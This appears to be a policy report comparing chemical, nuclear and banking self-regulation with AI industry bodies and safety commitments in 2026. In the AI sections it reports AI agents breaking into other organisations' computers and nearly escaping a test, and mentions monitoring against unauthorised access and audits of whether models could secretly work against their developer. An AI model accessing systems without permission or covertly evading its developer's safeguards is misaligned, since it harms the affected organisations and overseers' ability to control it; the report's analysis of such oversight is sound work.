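The experiments support the expectation that consumers lump AI developers together, although they tested opinions of AI systems, not of the companies. Neither set of experiments asked people about a product they knew well, and someone who uses Claude every day may have an opinion of it that a story about ChatGPT would hardly change.

Business customers probably judge developers more individually. They compare models before buying, and Anthropic's weaker quarter coincided with complaints about its own models. But those complaints were about performance, and doubts about safety could still apply to every developer. Such doubts might affect what customers buy only when an accident threatens their own operations.

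Investors seem to expect damage both to the developer at fault and to the industry. The incidents reveal little about staff.

The strongest evidence that one AI developer's failure affects the others comes from governments, though this isn't exactly evidence of a shared reputation. For now, the risk of regulation gives a careful developer a better reason to worry about its rivals' conduct than the risk of losing sales does.

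## Has a shared reputation produced self-regulation that works in other industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and banks have each set up bodies to protect their industry's reputation. The American chemical industry's programme seems to have limited how much one firm's accident hurt other firms' share prices, but its members' plants became no cleaner than those of non-members. The nuclear and banking bodies appear to have changed their members' behaviour more. Both could inspect members and penalise careless ones, which the chemical programme mostly could not.

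### The chemical industry after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It was the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide's chairman called it an industry issue rather than a Carbide issue. He had an obvious motive to say so, but his competitors agreed. A vice-president of Dow Chemical later said that a company with the best record in the world would still be hurt if another company had an accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover any chemical business, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

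King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The exceptions were people who lived within a few miles of a plant, presumably because they knew something about it.

In October 1989, the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Its six codes listed more than 100 practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and relations with neighbours. The codes required procedures but set no targets. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox point out that using less paper in its offices could have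 counted.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their paper. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this lenient approach.

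### What accidents did to other firms' shares

Barnett and King examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. They left out Bhopal, because it was so extreme, and accidents that injured nobody. Using an event study, they found that a firm lost about 1% of its value on average in the five days after its accident.

Before Bhopal, other firms in the same line of business lost about 0.3% after an average accident. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, they lost about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

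For a company worth $1 billion, a 1.1% loss is $11 million, which is small compared with the cost of rebuilding an industry's reputation. Barnett and King take no position on whether such losses led firms to create the programme, but they think fear of a much larger accident was part of the motive.

The estimates for the earlier periods rest on few accidents. About 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, and about 17% from between Bhopal and the programme. If each accident contributed a similar number of firms, those shares represent about four and sixteen accidents, compared with more than seventy after the programme began. Investors might also have become less worried as time passed, even without the programme. Barnett and King tested for this and found that time since Bhopal didn't explain the change. But the government began collecting figures on plants' toxic emissions in 1987,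 so outsiders were also learning about the industry from a source it didn't control.

Comparing accidents at members and non-members of the trade association gives better evidence for the programme. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than one at a non-member. Afterwards, members' accidents were no more costly to other firms than non-members'. A general improvement in attitudes to chemicals would have made both kinds of accident less costly, but Barnett and King found no significant benefit of that sort once they accounted for who had the accident.

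Members got no extra protection when another firm had an accident. A firm that joined was therefore protecting the rest of the industry from its own accidents, which is the kind of contribution that, by Olson's argument, firms will leave to others. Yet more than a hundred firms joined. Some were so large that they may have gained from a better industry reputation even if they paid more than their share. King and Lenox found that members tended to be bigger, more dependent on chemicals and better known, which they measured by asking business students which company names they recognised. Chemical companies also buy a lot from each other, so a large one can put pressure on its suppliers, although Barnett and King know of only a few anecdotes of this happening.

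### Did members' plants become cleaner?

King and Lenox tested whether joining Responsible Care changed firms' conduct, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Firms that joined were already dirtier than their competitors. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When they allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They found no sign in either analysis that the programme had made members improve faster.

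Comparing members of a self-regulation programme with non-members can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. The programme will look less effective than it is if the firms that find pollution hardest to cut are the most eager to join, and more effective than it is if firms that were about to clean up anyway join for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, and its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing about Louisiana has changed. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a better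 estimate of what membership does.

The published paper found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that what a company learns at its plants in one state doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution in another, which is debatable. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the working paper found no effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and increases of 7–9% in others. But neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

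King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a plant dirtier by acting as a kind of insurance. A firm that can point to its membership faces less pressure from critics and courts, so it can relax. Regulators may have added to the effect. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's current performance doesn't trigger a planned inspection, so inspectors seem to have rewarded members simply for belonging, which is at least as attractive to a careless firm as to a careful one.

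### How reputation can improve without conduct

Responsible Care apparently reduced the harm that members' accidents did to other firms, although members did not pollute less. One explanation is that an accident harms other firms less when people already understand the risk.

Suppose outsiders think a typical plant's chance of a serious accident is either 1% or 5% a year, with both equally likely, so their best estimate is 3%. After an accident at one plant, the higher figure looks more plausible, and their estimate for every similar plant rises to 4.3%. Now suppose that tours and safety reports had already convinced them that the risk was 3%. The same accident would not change their estimate for the other plants. The plants are equally dangerous in both cases, but the accident hurts the other plants' reputations only when outsiders are unsure of the risk.

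Members of Responsible Care did a lot of this kind of outreach, including thousands of plant tours. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had learned about its safety precautions and lost his fears, though he still expected accidents. The trade association also spent millions on advertising to make the industry seem more human.

Barnett and King favour this explanation, but they didn't measure how much firms told the public. Share prices would behave the same way if firms had falsely reassured people. A company decides what visitors see on a tour, and King and Lenox worry that a shared programme makes careful and careless firms harder to tell apart.

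Responsible Care may also have improved conduct that emissions figures don't measure. A plant can become less likely to explode without emitting less on an ordinary day. There is some evidence that members had fewer accidents in the programme's early years, and the industry upgraded a centre that puts emergency crews in touch with experts on the chemicals involved. The case against the programme is strong on pollution but much weaker on accidents, so it would be wrong to conclude that Responsible Care was only public relations.

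Still, the chemical industry's experience is a problem for the optimistic argument about shared reputation. If joint publicity removes most of the spillover, it also removes most of the reason for firms to police each other. An industry could then have an active, well-funded safety body whose main effect is to protect its members from the consequences of carelessness.

### Adding outside auditors

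*Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study, identified collective action problems in Responsible Care within five years of its launch. The obvious remedy was outside auditing, but the American trade association resisted it at first, arguing that a firm's own commitment should be enough. The association introduced a voluntary review in 1996, announced a larger reform in 2002 and made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

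*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change to third-party certification. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so certification could have prevented a few without the study detecting it. A similar explanation is less convincing for emissions, because plants report them every year.

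A likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors examine management systems. They check that a company sets environmental goals, assigns people to meet them and reviews progress. They don't require it to meet any particular emissions level, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork can pass. The programme may also have had less to add as regulation expanded. By one estimate, laws and regulations covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002.

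The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, with more plants reporting. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the audits made a difference.

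### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 affected nuclear utilities much as Bhopal affected chemical firms. Within months the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman, whom Barnett and King quote, explained that they did so because each licensee (a company with permission to run a reactor) "is a hostage of each other licensee."

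INPO inspects every American nuclear plant, using teams that include engineers borrowed from other utilities. The teams watch the staff at work and read the paperwork, and INPO then grades the plant. It shares the grades with the utilities' chief executives but not the public, so an executive whose plant gets a poor grade knows that the others have seen it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can also cost a utility money.

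INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, can. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice sent the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has seldom needed to involve the commission. Players in the trust game described earlier also rarely punished anyone, but the possibility of punishment was enough to change how they behaved.

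Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and American reactors did run far more reliably in the decades after it was founded. It is hard to say how much of that improvement was due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities had good reasons of their own to avoid breakdowns. Nearly every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, as they could with chemical firms in and outside Responsible Care.

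Utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. Most sold electricity in their own territory at state-controlled prices, so an engineer who spotted a fault at another company's plant wasn't helping a competitor take his employer's customers.

### The New York Clearing House

Banks share a reputation to an extreme degree, because depositors who lose faith in a bank can ruin it in days. Before the United States had a central bank, one bank's failure could make people doubt the others and rush to withdraw their money. A sound bank might then have to sell its assets cheaply to raise cash, and fail as a result.

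Every day, each of New York's banks received cheques drawn on the others. In 1853 the banks founded the New York Clearing House Association to settle these debts in one place. Yue and Ingram argue that this routine cooperation made it easier for the competing banks to regulate each other later. A bank also stood to lose access to the clearing house if the others expelled it.

During a panic, the clearing house lent members loan certificates, which they could use to settle debts with each other while keeping their cash for worried depositors. Borrowers paid interest of 6–10% a year to the banks that supported them.

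At first the banks pooled their reserves in a crisis. That scheme failed because careful banks got nothing for contributing, while reckless ones could take risks and rely on the pool. Charging borrowers interest solved this problem, since a bank with plenty of cash earned money by helping and a bank that was short had a reason not to borrow more than it needed.

The clearing house also screened applicants through a committee, and a majority of existing members had to approve each one. Members had to keep high reserves and report their condition every week. If a rumour spread about a member, the clearing house could examine that bank's books at any time. It could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Bad behaviour was hard to hide because there were only 50 or 60 members, all in one city and run by men who knew each other.

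Yue and Ingram cite their study with Luo, which found that clearing house membership cut a bank's risk of failure by 56%, after allowing for the possibility that safer banks were more likely to join. Non-members benefited too. The failure rate among all Manhattan commercial banks was lower than before the clearing house began regulating, and no higher than under government regulation after 1914. Non-members could therefore free ride on the calmer market, but members still had a reason to stay because only they could borrow certificates.

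The power to exclude also caused trouble. From the end of the 1890s, a growing number of trust companies, which had started out managing rich families' money, competed with banks for deposits and loans. The clearing house kept them out and refused to help them during the panic of 1907, and the crisis became much worse. Yue and Ingram also cite research by Barnett showing that large firms use industry bodies for their own ends. The clearing house seems to fit that pattern, although its members could fairly say they had never inspected the trust companies and had no duty to rescue them.

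The panic strengthened politicians who wanted the government to take over regulation. The clearing house had already made enemies by issuing small certificates that people used as money, which critics said was illegal. The Federal Reserve replaced it as regulator in 1914. The clearing house hadn't failed by its own standards, since it had issued certificates eight times before 1907 without losing a dollar, but the rules that protected its members were not enough to protect their market.

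### Three bodies compared

| | Responsible Care | INPO | New York Clearing House |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Compulsory for trade association members, including heavy polluters | Nearly every nuclear utility joined | Committee review and a majority vote |
| **Monitoring** | Self-assessment, then outside audits of management systems | Plant inspections, partly by engineers from other utilities | Weekly reports and examination of the books |
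| **Sanctions** | Expulsion possible but not used in the early years | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Suspension or expulsion, with loss of clearing and emergency loans |
| **Public backing** | No regulator to enforce the codes | A federal agency that can close plants | Almost none |
| **Rivalry** | Competitors, often also each other's customers | Mostly not competitors | Competitors in the same city |

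The clearing house is the most encouraging case for self-regulation by AI developers. Its members competed with each other and had no regulator behind them, yet they monitored each other closely and failed less often. The clearing house controlled a service they needed every day. INPO had no such service, but an insurer and a regulator made its grades matter. Responsible Care had no such service, and no insurer or regulator behind it.

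Three cases are too few to prove that sanctions made the difference. The clearing house was also small and local, and it dealt with balance sheets that other bankers could understand. Responsible Care covered far more varied companies with plants across the country. Barnett and King note reports that the association began to discipline lax members after the period they studied, but the later studies of emissions and accidents found no detectable improvement from certification. Punishing firms for poor paperwork may achieve little if the paperwork is weak evidence of safety.

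### What an AI body could copy

Inspections would be the easiest feature to adopt, because a few frontier developers are far simpler to visit than hundreds of chemical companies. An AI body would need its own inspectors, rather than staff borrowed from rival developers. Those staff could understand the work they were inspecting, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Nuclear utilities mostly didn't have this problem. The body would also need rules to stop its inspectors from leaving for a competitor soon after an inspection.

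AI inspectors should also learn from what the chemical auditors examined. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a testing policy knows little about whether its models are safe. Inspectors would do better to run tests themselves and count results such as how often an agent uses computers without permission. Developers might then train their models to do well on those tests, so inspectors would have to keep changing the tests.

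Showing each chief executive the others' grades would be easy, but it is less clear that a low grade would embarrass anyone. The head of a nuclear utility gained nothing from being less careful than his peers, while the head of an AI company might accept a low grade to stay ahead. Keeping grades private would encourage developers to admit problems, but customers still couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones.

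An effective penalty is the hardest feature to copy, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could demand a passing grade from developers that rent their computing power. But they also sell AI models, so a developer they turned away would accuse them of shutting out a competitor, and an antitrust regulator might agree. An insurer or a large group of customers would be a more credible enforcer. A government agency able to halt a dangerous model would also be more credible, if the inspectors could report to it as INPO can report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

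Developers could adapt the idea of loan certificates by agreeing in advance to lend security staff and computing power, for a fee, to a member during an accident. The agreement would have to be binding, because a developer that expected to win the member's customers would be tempted to hold back. The fee would give careful firms a direct return on being well prepared, as interest did for banks with plenty of cash.

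An AI body would also have to decide how to handle developers outside it. Strict entry rules keep careless firms from benefiting from the group's reputation, a problem Responsible Care failed to prevent. But these rules also leave those firms uninspected, and the public may not distinguish members from non-members when something goes wrong. In 1907, the New York banks could refuse to lend to the trust companies, but the panic at the trust companies still spread.

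## What do the AI industry's joint bodies require of their members?

In December 2026, AI developers had one working joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, and plans for two more. Several had also signed joint commitments in Washington and Paris. None of these arrangements has a published power to fine or expel a careless developer. The Forum asks companies for evidence of good practice when they apply to join, then relies on them to cooperate. The White House accord comes closest to inspection. It requires each signatory to hire an outside auditor, who reports to the company's own board.

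### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director told a congressional committee in June that it still had those six members (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum concentrates on large dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so most of its work would have little bearing on an accident like Alder's, in which an agent damages hospital records, even though that kind of accident would lead customers to leave Birch.

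To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to society and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also give evidence that it supports outside research and has a safety review that could delay or suspend a release. It promises to take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

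These conditions rule out a developer that denies its models are dangerous. A developer could still meet them if its safety review had never delayed anything, as long as the review had the power to do so. Responsible Care's codes had the same weakness, because they required chemical companies to have procedures but did not set targets.

The Forum's published rules give it no power to inspect, rank, fine or expel its members. Members' representatives sit on its board and their fees fund its work, so punishing a member would be awkward. All four developers whose models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were members, and the rules contain no penalty for such break-ins. They don't even require a yearly self-assessment like the one chemical companies had to complete.

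The size of the Forum's budget is unclear, but its research grants give some idea of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced that the four founders and several philanthropists had committed over $10 million to a fund for independent safety researchers. In June 2026, Meserole said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, so the total may have grown little in nearly three years. By comparison, Anthropic alone took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

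The Forum also publishes technical advice, which developers don't have to follow. In early 2025, for example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* listed briefs on how to report biological safety tests and where to set the thresholds in a company's safety framework.

### What members tell each other

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to make it easier to share sensitive information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories: flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with making weapons. Members decide for themselves what to share, and at first only members could receive the information.

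The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that, by February 2026, members had exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum believes this helped them make their models safer, but outsiders can't check because the exchange is confidential. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, which could include xAI without requiring it to join.

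The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders also can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it against a member that keeps quiet.

Members probably find it easier to report attacks by outsiders than their own mistakes. Reporting a jailbreak does a developer little harm, and the same trick may work on its competitors' models. Admitting that its own agent nearly escaped from a test could lead regulators to investigate and customers to leave. The Forum's categories also fit attacks better than mistakes. A badly configured test environment, which Irregular's spokesperson said was involved in Meta's breach, is neither a flaw in the model nor an attack on it.

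In a brief on reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for companies that share information. It also described voluntary briefings to government, which could be informal and cover whatever both sides agreed was useful. Because these briefings are voluntary, a developer can say nothing about an embarrassing failure unless a law requires a report.

### Working together against copying

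The clearest case of rivals acting together through the Forum is their response to a threat to their sales. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a new model on a more capable model's answers, which is often much cheaper than building one from scratch. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with their findings.

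Developers have an unusually strong reason to cooperate against copying. Each of them loses money to it, reporting a suspicious account takes little effort, and the suspected culprits are outside the group. Nobody has to delay a model or criticise another member. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, by which it meant taking their capabilities. A member that skips safety tests free-rides on the other members' good name, and stopping that would mean confronting one of their own.

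There is also a safety argument for the cooperation. A copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and Meserole told Congress that protecting vital infrastructure would be impossible without dealing with copying. The effort shows what members will do together when they stand to lose a lot and the remedy requires little of them. Even then, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared.

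### A standards authority that hadn't opened

In July 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body with more power than the Forum. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and for deceptive behaviour.

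At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. This second stage would do more to prevent free riding, because a developer can skip voluntary tests and get to market ahead of a more careful rival.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that someone should test the models, but he had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones. Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

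Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing how to set up a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The proposed authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. At the end of September, nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its standards.

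The authority had probably not opened by early December. The news aggregator Archyde reported a launch in October, but The Information had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027, and none of the three appears to have announced a launch since. OpenAI made the firmest company statement on 15 September, when it confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two. In November, OpenAI chose its own outside evaluators, although the companies planned for the authority to certify auditors.

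### A place to report near misses

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is also still a plan. Its backers are the members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations associated with the chipmaker Nvidia. They published a draft on 4 August 2026 and invited others to help develop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

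SAFE participants would report accidents and near misses in confidence, tell any affected organisation, and study the causes together. This could produce tests and security settings that other companies could reuse. SAFE would cover the whole system around a model, including its tools, the computers it runs on and the people watching it. It could therefore handle a faulty test environment, which doesn't fit easily into the Forum's categories.

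SAFE's backers want it to concentrate on learning rather than on blame or enforcement. That should encourage companies to report incidents, especially near misses, which the public would otherwise never hear about. But SAFE wouldn't help Birch make Alder more careful, except by showing Alder how to avoid a mistake someone else made. A company that keeps its failures to itself could still use what the others learned, so SAFE is open to the same free riding as the Forum.

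### The White House accord

Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a safety plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The document is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

Each signatory of the accord promises four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them from accessing computers without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems, and an outside auditor checks it independently. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them. The accord has no formal enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*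 (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December, the companies agreed to have an auditor by the end of the month and minimum standards by the end of January. CNA reports that by 31 December they will also form their internal teams and announce how they will introduce the controls, and that they will "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

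The auditors start work up to a month before the standards are due, and the committee may review a company's compliance on or before the day the standards take effect. The committee may therefore have little to assess in its first review. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own, and a company that writes its own could require only what it already does.

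Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The audits could still be useful if the auditors have good access and can publish their findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November and linked their work to the accord. OpenAI promised them access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI expects public reports, so Anthropic and Google may learn something about how careful OpenAI is. The accord's four layers don't appear to require public reports, because the audit reports go to the company's own board.

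Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord's clearest advantage over the Forum is that it includes xAI, whose accidents could discredit the other developers.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, France announced further commitments signed by governments and companies. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut their systems down when something goes wrong. They also promised to follow common technical standards. Test results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The directory could help customers compare developers.

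Sources differ on who signed the call. BetaKit reports ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, while Libnanews reports seven, including Microsoft. The call remained open to new supporters, which may explain the difference. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

### Who has promised what

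| | Companies | Main duties | Who checks | Penalties | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Show safety practices on entry, pay fees, share information voluntarily | The Forum, on entry | None published | xAI, Chinese developers |
| **Standards Authority (planned)** | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Follow standards on testing, incidents and auditors | Certified auditors | Not announced | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not among the planners |
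| **SAFE (proposed)** | More than 120 organisations support the plan | Report incidents in confidence, notify victims | Joint reviews of incidents | None planned | Too early to tell |
| **White House accord** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of control | An auditor that each company hires | None | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers |
| **Paris call** | Seven or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Allow tests, warn of problems, shut down failing systems | Independent testers | None announced | Google, Meta |

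Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that belong to the Forum, plan to found the Standards Authority, and signed both the accord and the Paris call. They also depend on AI for nearly all their income, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses. This is consistent with developers joining to protect the industry's reputation, because a collapse of trust in AI would hurt these two most. But they may also have had other reasons to join, since both had to recover from embarrassing breaches in 2026 and both could lose a lot of business to cheaper competitors.

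### Accidents or the threat of law?

The utilities founded INPO within months of the Three Mile Island accident, but no comparable accident preceded the Frontier Model Forum. When the Forum explained its purpose in 2023, it cited work on AI safety by the American and British governments, the European Union and the G7. Its founders had made voluntary commitments at the White House earlier that year, and OpenAI described the research fund as an important part of keeping one of them.

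Hassabis's proposal also looks more like a response to governments than to accidents. He spent months describing it to officials and other developers before publishing it in July, so he must have started before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the meantime, Washington abruptly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model. TechCentral describes the industry as uniting behind the plan so that nothing as chaotic would happen again.

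The timing of SAFE fits the accidents better. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported the alliance's formation on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The draft for SAFE came out five days after Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. The accord and the Paris call are harder to interpret because they followed both the breaches and calls for regulation, and governments brought the companies together.

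Preventing regulation does not seem to have been developers' main aim. Hassabis wanted his tests to become compulsory, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept planning a joint body even after the draft executive order had failed and the threat of regulation had passed. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for tighter rules.

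But calling for a law carries little risk when the president opposes one, and the threat of regulation had only moved elsewhere. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would legislate safety rules for frontier developers, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The government published its review of the OpenAI breach the same day, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A week later, the governor of California released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set the basic standards. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), these would let California order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

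A developer might sincerely want regulation and still prefer a single national test, which it had helped write, over a different law in every state and country. Such a developer would be trying to shape the law more than to prevent it, which fits the record better than outright opposition does.

Australia's plan is also the best evidence so far that one developer's failure can lead to rules for the others. OpenAI's agent got into the health statistics website, but the rules would apply to every frontier developer operating in the country, including careful ones. The government may have been considering such rules anyway, and it hadn't yet drafted the law or set a starting date.

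The companies would say they are filling a gap left by the government. The history of the Standards Authority supports this, because they asked for federal oversight first. It is less clear that they would still welcome that oversight. An authority with its own staff and standards would be a convenient model for a later law, and the companies that founded it would have an advantage over everyone who had to adapt to it.

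### A cartel?

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which supports his claim that he objects to how the Americans want to make the rules rather than to rules themselves.

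Other critics make a similar argument about Chinese competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against allowing the companies to form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. A Mozilla report had estimated that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the leading American ones. Both critics accept that the developers' fears are genuine, so the question is how much commercial interests influence the developers' proposals.

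The developers can partly answer the charge that they are trying to shut out rivals. Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups and academic systems, applies to American and foreign frontier models alike, and gives open-source developers a place on the board. Anthropic argues that copied models threaten national security as well as its own business, because they often lack safeguards. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also point out that their companies have held back some of their own models. A company that holds back a model while its rivals keep selling theirs gives up revenue, which is hard to explain as an attempt to shut those rivals out.

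But the exemption for start-ups doesn't fully protect them. Hassabis expects developers to volunteer for testing because it will carry prestige, but that prestige can put untested competitors at a disadvantage. If hospitals bought only tested models, an exempt start-up would still have to pay for the tests or lose the business. A compulsory test would also keep out a Chinese developer that refused to hand over its model, even if the model was safe.

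The same rule can both exclude competitors and protect an industry's reputation, as when the New York Clearing House kept the trust companies out. It therefore matters whether an entry standard measures safety or something else. The Forum requires safety practices, but it also requires members to be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, so a small developer can't join however careful it is. That makes sense for a forum about the most powerful models, but it would be a bad basis for telling customers which developers to trust.

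### Is reputation the reason?

Some people think a shared reputation already drives these efforts. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* claims that AI companies know they are hostages of one another, as INPO's first chairman said of nuclear utilities. It adds that American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after Three Mile Island. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came close to the same idea when he praised Hassabis's plan and spoke of avoiding "any one model drop that breaks the world", though he could want to prevent a disaster without thinking about the industry's image.

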